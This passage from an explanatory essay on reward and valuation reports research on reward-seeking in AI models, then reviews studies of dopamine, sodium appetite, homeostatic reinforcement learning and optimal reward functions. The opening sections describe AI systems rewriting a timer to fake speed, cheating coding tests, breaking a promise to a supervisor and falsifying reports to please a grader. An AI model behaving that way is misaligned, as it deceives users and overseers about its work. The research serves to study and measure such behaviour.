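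The line between the two kinds isn't always clear. One reply to Turner's post mentions an AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly but rewrote the timer to show zero seconds. It's unclear whether the timer is part of the reward function or only something the reward function reads, like a camera. Another reply suggests that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, has something like a wish to "solve the task", where the task means whatever a test would accept. That goal would be closer to reward than to what the user had in mind, but it wouldn't be a desire for reward itself.

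### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to help its user can write the same code. To tell them apart, we need a situation where the two aims lead to different code. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such situations by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

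Telling a model in the prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well. Capable models may guess that this is a test and give the answer they think the testers want. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. So the researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described the preferences as established facts. The documents described what various parties liked but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

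The preferences concerned matters of style, such as whether Python code builds a list with a loop or with a compact form called a comprehension. If a model learns that graders like comprehensions and starts writing them, it may only have inferred that users like them too. OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, its own account of the work, adds that the documents may simply have brought comprehensions to mind. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

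gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when users like them.

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. A model that was merely primed to use comprehensions would have a gap of zero, because it would use them equally often in both copies.

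Raw percentages make it hard to compare habits that start from different rates, so the main results use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent is about as large as one from 88 to 95.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. They may be right, and this version did lean more towards users than the original had. Still, it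 is safer to use the method to compare models than to treat a single positive gap as proof of what a model cares about.

The main experiment made that kind of comparison using four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 for ability without any safety training. The researchers set four parties against one another in pairs, the fourth being a fictional European law. Testing each pair in both directions with three style choices required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against every other party. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful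 on others.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that matters more than whether to use a list comprehension. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who insist on finishing the task.

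| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate of breaking the promise before it had seen any of the documents. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader preferred honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

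Reward hacking seems to make models more reward-seeking. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward shapes a model's habits and then has no further role. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it took the grader to reward, and its choice reversed when the documents were reversed. Evidence from inside other models also counts against the idea. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that suppressing its internal representation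 of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Although a policy doesn't need to represent its grader, some policies do, and the representation affects how they behave.

These models don't necessarily value reward for its own sake. The definition deliberately covers both models that seek approval as an end and models that seek it to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) lists several similar aims, including getting high reward on the current task, having each action reinforced, and being deployed. Models with these different aims could write the same code today and behave differently later. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who first saw o3's reasoning from late in this training found it less worrying because they took o3 to be "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", which the promise experiment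 can't confirm.

The experiment doesn't meet Turner's test either. The model that broke its promise was still completing its task, and code with the quotation marks the grader rewarded still works. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after finding information about a grader that rewarded even numbers. That answer would earn reward while failing the task, but Højmark and colleagues picked the transcript by hand as an illustration, and the model did nothing to the reward signal itself.

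### When training favours reward-seeking

The effect seen in o3 may not occur in other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The null result could mean that this training didn't make Olmo more reward-seeking, or that the documents didn't affect its behaviour enough for the method to work. Each result comes from a single model, but a general claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking needs to explain both.

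Some recent theoretical work examines when training leads a model to pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the likelihood of a motive as depending on whether it leads to behaviour that training selects and how likely the model was to have it in the first place. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reasoning about reward will win out over habits that earn reward without such reasoning, and finds that more varied training favours the reasoning.

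Variety in the training problems could affect which methods a model learns. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time with a trick specific to that kind of problem, and 1 per cent of the time by asking what the grader will check. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and everything else it tries earns 0. Early in training, the policy-gradient rule reinforces each method, on average, in proportion to how often the model uses it. If all 1,000 training problems are of one kind, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as asking about the grader. If the problems are instead divided evenly among 100 kinds, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced on only 10 problems. Asking about the grader is still reinforced on all 1,000, so it gets ten times as much reinforcement as any single trick.

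If the model starts out asking about the grader only 0.1 per cent of the time, it takes 1,000 kinds of problem to give the same advantage. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its toy model, where greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it against real training runs.

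Variety in the training tasks could alone favour working out what the user wants and doing it as much as working out what the grader will check, because both are useful on almost every task. In 2022, Turner similarly allowed that a broad curriculum might strengthen reasoning about reward, but noted that it would select equally hard for doing the rewarded activities. The quality of the grading determines whether one strategy gets more reward than the other. If 1 task in 10 rewards code that passes a careless test but doesn't work, a model that works out what the grader will check gets more reward on that task than one that does what the user wants, and the same on the other nine.

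## Is the same outcome always worth the same?

If the outside world alone determined what an outcome is worth, the same outcome would be worth the same to any agent at any time. Experimenters can test this by keeping the outcome the same and changing something about the animal or person who receives it. They can't observe worth directly, so they infer it from choices, facial expressions, or the activity of dopamine neurons, which are cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine.

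The firing of many dopamine neurons resembles the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning, which is the reward an agent gets minus the reward it expected. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, explains that these neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected, fire less than usual when it is worse, and don't respond when it is just as expected. In a learning algorithm, a positive error raises the value of whatever led to the outcome, and a negative error lowers it. It matters here whether the error measures how many more millilitres of juice a monkey got than it expected, or how much more the juice was worth to the monkey.

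### The same extra juice

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, began by measuring how much two monkeys valued different amounts of juice. On each trial, a monkey chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble between two equally likely amounts. Bars on a screen showed the amounts, and the monkey chose by looking at an option. The researchers adjusted the guaranteed amount until the monkey was equally likely to choose either option. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

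On one day, the certainty equivalent of a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml was 0.76 ml. If we set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as a prize in two new gambles. The certainty equivalent of a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.25, and that of a gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml has a utility of 0.75. They kept dividing the range in this way until they had enough points to draw a curve. The probability stayed at one half and the amounts changed, whereas with Anna's book we varied only the probability.

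Both monkeys had S-shaped utility curves. Utility rose slowly for small amounts, steeply for medium ones and slowly again for large ones, unlike Bernoulli's logarithm, which keeps getting flatter as amounts increase. The monkeys accordingly took risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when they were large. The curves also predicted the certainty equivalents of 12 new gambles better than the average amount of juice alone did.

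The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys watched and drank without making choices. A cue announced one of three gambles, and the juice arrived 1.5 seconds later. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 ml more than the average:

| Gamble | Average | Surprise from the larger amount | Size of the dopamine response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.7 |
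| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.6 |

The last column gives effect sizes, which compare the response with the neurons' usual activity. The response was about twice as large for the middle gamble, where the monkeys' utility curves were steepest, so the responses followed marginal utility. If the neurons had responded to millilitres, the three numbers would have been about the same. For example, suppose utility rises by 0.36 between 0.5 and 0.8 ml but by only 0.14 between 0.1 and 0.4 ml. The utility of the larger amount is then 0.18 above the expected utility in the first case and 0.07 above it in the second.

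The result was much weaker for disappointments. When the monkeys got the smaller amount, 0.15 ml below the average, the population of neurons showed no significant relation to marginal utility, although 14 individual neurons did. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to fire less. They also suggest that the curves may not have properly measured how bad a loss was for the monkeys.

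The researchers also gave the monkeys juice at random moments. The expected reward at any moment was close to zero, so the dopamine response should follow the utility of the whole amount. It did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys. The researchers then fed the recorded responses into a learning algorithm, which learned to value a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml more highly than one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, and the monkeys also preferred the one with the wider range. A brain could therefore learn these preferences from dopamine responses, although the result doesn't show that the preferences originate in those responses.

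These experiments show that the worth of an extra millilitre of juice depends on the size of the serving, but they don't show that the worth of a given serving changes. The monkeys' choices did not depend significantly on how much juice they had already received that day, which is the experiment's closest equivalent to wealth in Bernoulli's theory. The results are therefore consistent with reward being a fixed, S-shaped function of the amount. Evidence against that view would have to come from a case in which the whole outcome stays the same but its worth changes.

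### The same salt water

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when their bodies are short of sodium. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in six rats in both conditions. After a five-second tone, the rat could lick a solution that was salty one time in four and sugary otherwise. Under normal conditions, the rats stopped licking when they tasted salt, and the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. After a drug made the same rats lose sodium, they licked the salty solution vigorously, and the activity peaked higher than it did for sugar.

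The dopamine neurons don't seem to cause this change. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these neurons supply, the rats' appetite for salt stayed the same. The researchers conclude that dopamine neurons detect the change in how the rat values salt, but that something elsewhere in the brain must cause it.

A rat can learn from a taste as soon as it finds it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, asked whether a rat's desires would change before it could learn in this way. They fitted rats with a tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the tube delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted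 nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a sodium shortage, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the salt had only ever disgusted them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

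This is hard to explain if the rats stored one value for the lever and changed it only after new outcomes. Every outcome had been bad, so the stored value should have stayed negative until they tasted the salt again and liked it. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and worked out what that taste was worth in their present condition.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a formula for this. Leaving aside later events, it gives the pull of a cue as

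r + log κ,

where r is what the animal has learned and κ (kappa) is a positive number that depends on its bodily state. In their simulation, a cue for strong salt had a learned value of −1.3. If the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue still repels. If a shortage raises κ to 7.4, its logarithm is about 2, and the cue's value becomes 0.7. When a change of state makes a good thing better or worse, as hunger does with food, Zhang and colleagues multiply r by κ instead. Multiplying wouldn't work for the salt lever, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative.

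The formula describes the result well but explains less than it seems to. It gives no way to calculate κ from the size of the shortage, and we have to add the assumption that the shortage affects cues for salt but not for sugar.

### When behaviour lags behind

Animals don't always recalculate so quickly. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats that were short of sodium for the first time didn't repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt again in that state. In other experiments, rats in the same state did press a lever that had a distinctive link with salt. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive cue makes the difference, because its appeal can change at once, while a rat that relies on its memory of how an action turned out can only recall a bad outcome.

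Outcome devaluation is a standard test of whether an animal acts on what an outcome is worth to it now. Researchers teach the animal to press a lever for a food, let it eat as much of that food as it wants, and then see whether it still presses when no food arrives. If it stops, it is taking the food's present worth into account, and if it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* describes a habit as a response that a stimulus triggers automatically, and a goal-directed action as one that depends on its outcome and that outcome's current utility.

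Noticing that a food's worth has changed is also different from acting on it. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* reports an experiment in which researchers temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. The monkeys needed the rear part to update a food's worth after eating their fill, and the front part to use the new worth when choosing between pictures that stood for foods. They didn't need the front part to choose between foods they could see. People can also fail to act on a change in worth. In *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, volunteers had to respond for outcomes that were still valuable and hold back from those that no longer were. Volunteers with more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex did this better.

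So an animal that keeps behaving as before may not yet have adjusted to a change in what the outcome is worth to it. The delivery robot that kept climbing the ramp after the reward fell was in a similar position.

### Wanting and liking

A rat that goes eagerly to a lever wants something, but it may not enjoy what it gets. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence that dopamine produces pleasure, or the learning that follows from it, and rejected both ideas. They proposed that dopamine gives outcomes and their cues a motivational pull, which they called incentive salience. Researchers now often call this pull "wanting" and the immediate pleasure "liking". They measure "liking" in rats by facial and bodily reactions. Rats stick out their tongues sideways and lick their paws after a pleasant taste, and gape after a disgusting one.

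Wanting a reward and enjoying it usually go together, but they can separate. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes cocaine users who worked for a dose too low for them to feel, and chose it over salt water. Zhang and colleagues attribute cravings to repeated drug use, which makes the dopamine system more sensitive and so raises κ. A cue can then become more attractive even if the person remembers the drug accurately and expects little pleasure from it. If the learned value is 1 and κ rises from 1 to 3, the pull triples while the memory stays the same. Zhang and colleagues identify this pull with decision utility, which Kahneman and colleagues had distinguished from the pleasure itself.

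In the salt experiment, "wanting" and "liking" changed together. More than four in five rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever before any salt arrived, and when it did, their positive reactions were about 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. The experiment shows that an animal can come to want something without first learning that it now likes it, but it isn't evidence that wanting and liking can separate.

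An animal may need both because, as Dayan (2022) suggests in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, "liking" is a quick estimate of a value that takes longer to find out. Food benefits an animal mostly through its nutrients, but digestion is so slow that the animal would struggle to connect that benefit with the choice that led to it. Taste provides an immediate estimate, which the animal withdraws once signals from the gut indicate what the food was worth.

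Suppose a sweet taste suggests that a food will provide a benefit of 1. The animal immediately credits its choice with 1 as a guess. After digestion, it subtracts the guess and adds the actual benefit. If the actual benefit is 1, the two cancel, so digestion brings no further surprise and the total stays at 1. If the food contains nothing useful, the animal subtracts 1 and adds nothing, so the total is 0. The guess doesn't change what the animal eventually learns, but in Dayan's simulations, a learner with a good guess found the value of the situation much faster. This account of the purpose of pleasure is a proposal and hasn't been established, but it would explain why a sweet food with no calories can be pleasant and still lose its appeal.

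### Distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for how worth depends on the body. They describe an animal's internal state by a list of quantities, such as its temperature and the amounts of water and glucose in its body. Each has a set point, the level the body tries to maintain. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points:

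D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the present level of each quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how quickly the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Someone who is 500 ml short of water drinks one 200 ml glass after another. We measure in units of 100 ml and set n at 4 and m at 2, so with a single need the drive is the square of the distance.

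| Glass | Water before | Water after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 500 ml short | 300 ml short | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Second | 300 ml short | 100 ml short | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Third | 100 ml short | 100 ml over | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 100 ml over | 300 ml over | 1 | 9 | −8 |

The glasses are identical, but the first two are good, the third is useless and the fourth is harmful. The right amount also depends on how large the shortage is. To someone who is 100 ml short, half a glass is worth 1 and a full glass is worth nothing.

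The worth of a glass also depends on the person's other needs. With no other needs, the second glass is worth 8. If the person is also very hungry, with food levels 5 units below the set point, the same glass reduces the drive only from √(81 + 625) = 26.6 to √(1 + 625) = 25.0, so it is worth about 1.6. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with the finding that hunger suppresses other motives, such as sex.

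Their definition also gives a reason to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the total fall in drive, whatever path the animal took. An animal that strays 3 units from its set point and then returns gets rewards of −9 and +9, which add up to 0, the same total as if it had stayed put, even if the excursion nearly killed it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the excursion comes to −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9, so staying put is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises discounted distance from the set point.

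Future needs count as well as present ones. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. By the formula, warming up from the right temperature is harmful if nothing follows, but worthwhile if a chill is on the way. Keramati and Gutkin think the κ formula can't explain this early warming, because the animal isn't short of warmth when the cue comes.

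The body takes a while to absorb a drink, so an animal has to estimate K from the taste. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that brought water to their mouths but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs, even though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Water can therefore meet an animal's need without being rewarding if the animal doesn't taste it.

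The estimate can also be wrong. Rats that are short of sodium and have never had lithium chloride drink it as readily as sodium chloride because the two taste similar, even though lithium chloride contains no sodium. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with simulated rats that follow Keramati and Gutkin's formula. This isn't strong evidence for the formula, because they had assumed that the two salts taste the same to an inexperienced rat and had tuned the simulation to match real rats' low preference for potassium. The same simulated rats also reproduced how dopamine responses to sodium grow with a shortage and shrink as the rat recovers. This is better evidence, because the researchers hadn't used those responses for the tuning.

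People and animals also eat when they don't need to. To allow for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very tasty food or drink. If the four glasses contained lemonade with a T of 10, their rewards would be 26, 18, 10 and 2, so our drinker would finish all four. The reward for a fifth would be −6. The addition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since we can explain any excess by choosing a suitable T. With T added, a drink's worth also no longer depends only on the distance from the set point.

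### The same picture and the same 50 points

In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), McDougle, Ballard and colleagues tested whether people could learn from an abstract picture, which meets no bodily need, as they learn from money or points, simply because it was their goal at the time. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), reports that they could. People learned which actions to choose with new images in place of familiar prizes, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine.

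In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) replicated the effect on learning with a similar task. Volunteers had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Before each attempt, they saw two unfamiliar abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as a non-goal. The right key brought up the goal image, and a wrong key brought up the non-goal image. In some blocks, the volunteers saw "+1" or "+0" instead.

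Volunteers learned from the images, but less well than from points. Learning also got worse as the number of pairs of images in a block rose from one to four, even though only one pair mattered on any attempt. In another experiment, where all blocks had the same number of goal images, volunteers learned better when a simple rule identified the goals, such as "all the goals are solid shapes", than when they had to remember each combination of shape, colour and filling. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people build a temporary reward function for their current goal, hold it in working memory at first, and gradually replace it with a simpler rule if they can.

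People could have learned from the goal image only because it showed that they had pressed the right key, without finding the image rewarding. The brain scans are evidence against this explanation, but they aren't conclusive, because they measure blood flow. They can show activity in a circuit that uses dopamine, but they don't measure dopamine directly.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated goals from likings in another way. In most experiments on choice, people have to pick the option they like best, so the best-liked option is also the one that fits the goal. These researchers sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. How well an option fitted the goal then explained both choices and brain activity better than how much people liked it. But they also found separate signals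 that followed liking, which suggests that people still register how much they like each option even when they have to pick the worst.

Goals may also explain why an outcome's worth depends on what else was available. Getting $1 feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points three times in four and the worse one did so one time in four. In another pair, the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point. Participants later chose between the worse symbol from the first pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the second, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

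The usual explanation is that the brain rescales amounts to fit the range on offer:

rescaled value = (points − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Ten points out of a possible 10 and 1 point out of a possible 1 both become 1. The two symbols are then worth 0.25 and 0.75 on average, so people prefer the wrong one. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people add a bonus for reaching their goal of making the best available choice:

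value = ω × (1 if the goal is reached, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points,

with the points on a comparable scale. The weight ω (omega) says how much the goal counts.

To compare these explanations, they ran an experiment in which people chose between symbols from two sets of three, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. In pairs from the first set, the 50-point symbol appeared only with the 14-point one, so it was the better choice. In pairs from the second set, it appeared only with the 86-point one, so it was the worse choice. All three symbols also appeared together equally often in both sets. If the brain rescales by the range of the whole set, both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. On the goal account, their values differ because the first middle symbol was the best choice half the time it appeared and the second never was. With ω at 0.5 and 50 points counted as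 0.5, their average values are 0.5 and 0.25.

When people later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they estimated the first symbol's value at 56 on average and the second's at 39. The results were similar in a second sample of 55 people.

Rescaling can still explain this if people treat each pair as its own range. The first middle symbol then scores 1 beside the 14-point symbol, and the second scores 0 beside the 86-point one. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge this, so they ran a version in which all three symbols and their points stayed on the screen even when people could choose between only two of them, and the preference remained. However, in an older set of data from 60 people, which included losses as well as gains, a statistical comparison slightly favoured rescaling. Molinaro and Collins also assumed that people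 aimed for the best available option, without measuring what they aimed for.

The goal account currently seems the better of the two, though people may well do some of both. On either account, 50 points can be worth more or less depending on what came with them.

### Putting the body and the goal in the state

A fixed reward function can account for most of these experiments, because in reinforcement learning a reward can depend on the state, and the state can include the body. A rat that is short of sodium and one that isn't are then in different states, so the same function can assign different rewards to the same salt water. Keramati and Gutkin set up their theory this way, with a learner whose states include both internal and external conditions. We also used a single formula to calculate the different rewards of the drinker's four glasses.

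The same reply works for goals. The state can include the instruction "this picture is your goal", and a fixed function can give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The state can also include the other options on the screen. We did something similar for the night watchman when we added the door he had checked at midnight to his state.

The reply is mathematically correct, because whenever a reward depends on something, we can add that thing to the state. Doing so also doesn't let an agent choose its own reward, since a rat's sodium level is as much a physical fact as the amount of salt in the water.

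But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that the outcome by itself has a fixed worth. The reward for a glass of water depends on how much water is already in the drinker, and the reward for a picture depends on what the person is trying to do. These are still facts about the agent when we include them in the state, even if, like Barto, we call the inside of an animal its internal environment.

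The function itself may also differ between agents. Two animals with the same amount of water in their bodies can have different set points, so the same drink could bring one closer to its set point and push the other past it. If we also put the set points in the state, one function would serve both animals. We could do the same for the three players of the video game by including in the state whether the player wants to be fast, peaceful or thorough. But once the state contains everything that each agent cares about, the single function just looks up what the agent wants and applies it, so its existence is compatible with the view that worth depends on the agent.

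The reply also faces a difficulty as an account of how animals learn. Before the test, the rats had encountered the salt lever at least 50 times, always when their sodium levels were normal. A learner that stores a separate value for each bodily state would have had no experience of a sodium shortage, and so no reason to approach the lever. But the rats approached it the first time they saw it while short of sodium. They must have been able to work out, from the remembered taste and their current bodily state, that the salt was now worth having.

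## Do circumstances decide what an agent should value?

Rats seek out salt when they are short of sodium and avoid it when they have plenty. The worth of the salt depends on the rat, but it hardly seems a matter of taste, because a rat with the opposite preferences would not live long. This suggests that perhaps only one reward or utility function suits an agent's body and surroundings, and that an agent with any other is making a mistake. The best support for this idea comes from research on natural selection and on repeated bets.

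### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function natural selection would favour. They distinguish reward, which a creature learns from during its life, from fitness, which measures how successful the whole life was. Suppose we have a learning agent, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F. The optimal reward function is then

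r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h),

where h is the full history of one life spent learning from r. The creature tries to maximise its reward and may know nothing about F.

They searched for such a function in a simulated world, Hungry–Thirsty. Walls with gaps divide its 6-by-6 grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations change only between lives. At each step, the creature can move to a neighbouring square, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the creature can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that thirst returns.

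The walk from water to food takes 5 steps if the two corners are close and 16 if they are far apart. A creature that drinks and goes directly to the food has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of arriving able to eat in the first case, but only 19 per cent (0.9¹⁶) in the second. One that wanders will have a much lower chance.

The reward could depend only on whether the creature was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, simulating lives of 75,000 steps and averaging the fitness. This was the best:

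| State | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The simplest candidate reward function, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that creatures with this function explored too little. If ordinary steps bring a small negative reward, whatever the creature has tried soon looks worse than what it hasn't, so it keeps trying new things. A reward of 0 doesn't have this effect. Penalising hunger helped, but every function that beat the best hunger-only function also penalised thirst.

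In the best reward function, a hungry creature loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it is worth about 0.4 to a creature that stays hungry. That is almost as much as the 0.5 for a step without hunger, so the creature has a reason to drink long before it discovers that drinking lets it eat. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the creatures avoided thirst so carefully that they ate too rarely.

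We shouldn't read meaning into all four numbers, though. The table gives a creature that has just eaten a higher reward when it is thirsty (1.0) than when it isn't (0.5). Creatures spent so few steps without hunger that Singh and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis of thirst, so this difference may have had little effect on fitness.

In a second simulation, the food was in two boxes, and a creature had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a life of 20,000, so nothing the creature did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Creatures with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which a biologist would probably call play, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

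In the first world, the value of water follows from the rule about thirst. That rule holds in every life, so selection can build water's value into the reward function, but each creature still has to learn where the water is.

### The same world with a different agent

The best reward function also depends on how the agent thinks. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but can give it any reward function.

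The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead and never needs more than eight. A bird that looks eight steps ahead does best with the designer's own goal, a reward of 1 for each worm. One that looks only a few steps ahead often can't foresee any worm, so it does better with an extra reward for actions it hasn't taken recently, which makes it search the corridors systematically. A bird that can't look ahead acts at random whatever its reward function.

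In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it needed to. But it couldn't see a worm until reaching it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had just searched.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 600 |
| Gets a reward only for eating | about 1 |
| Has the best reward function found | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 11,530 |

The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. A designer who cared only about how many worms the bird ate should therefore have rewarded it mostly for novelty, unless they could give it a better memory.

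Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal different from its designer's. All real animals have limits, and two species living in the same corridors under the same fitness rule could need different rewards because one remembers more. The world alone therefore can't determine the best reward function, but the world, the fitness rule and the agent together might.

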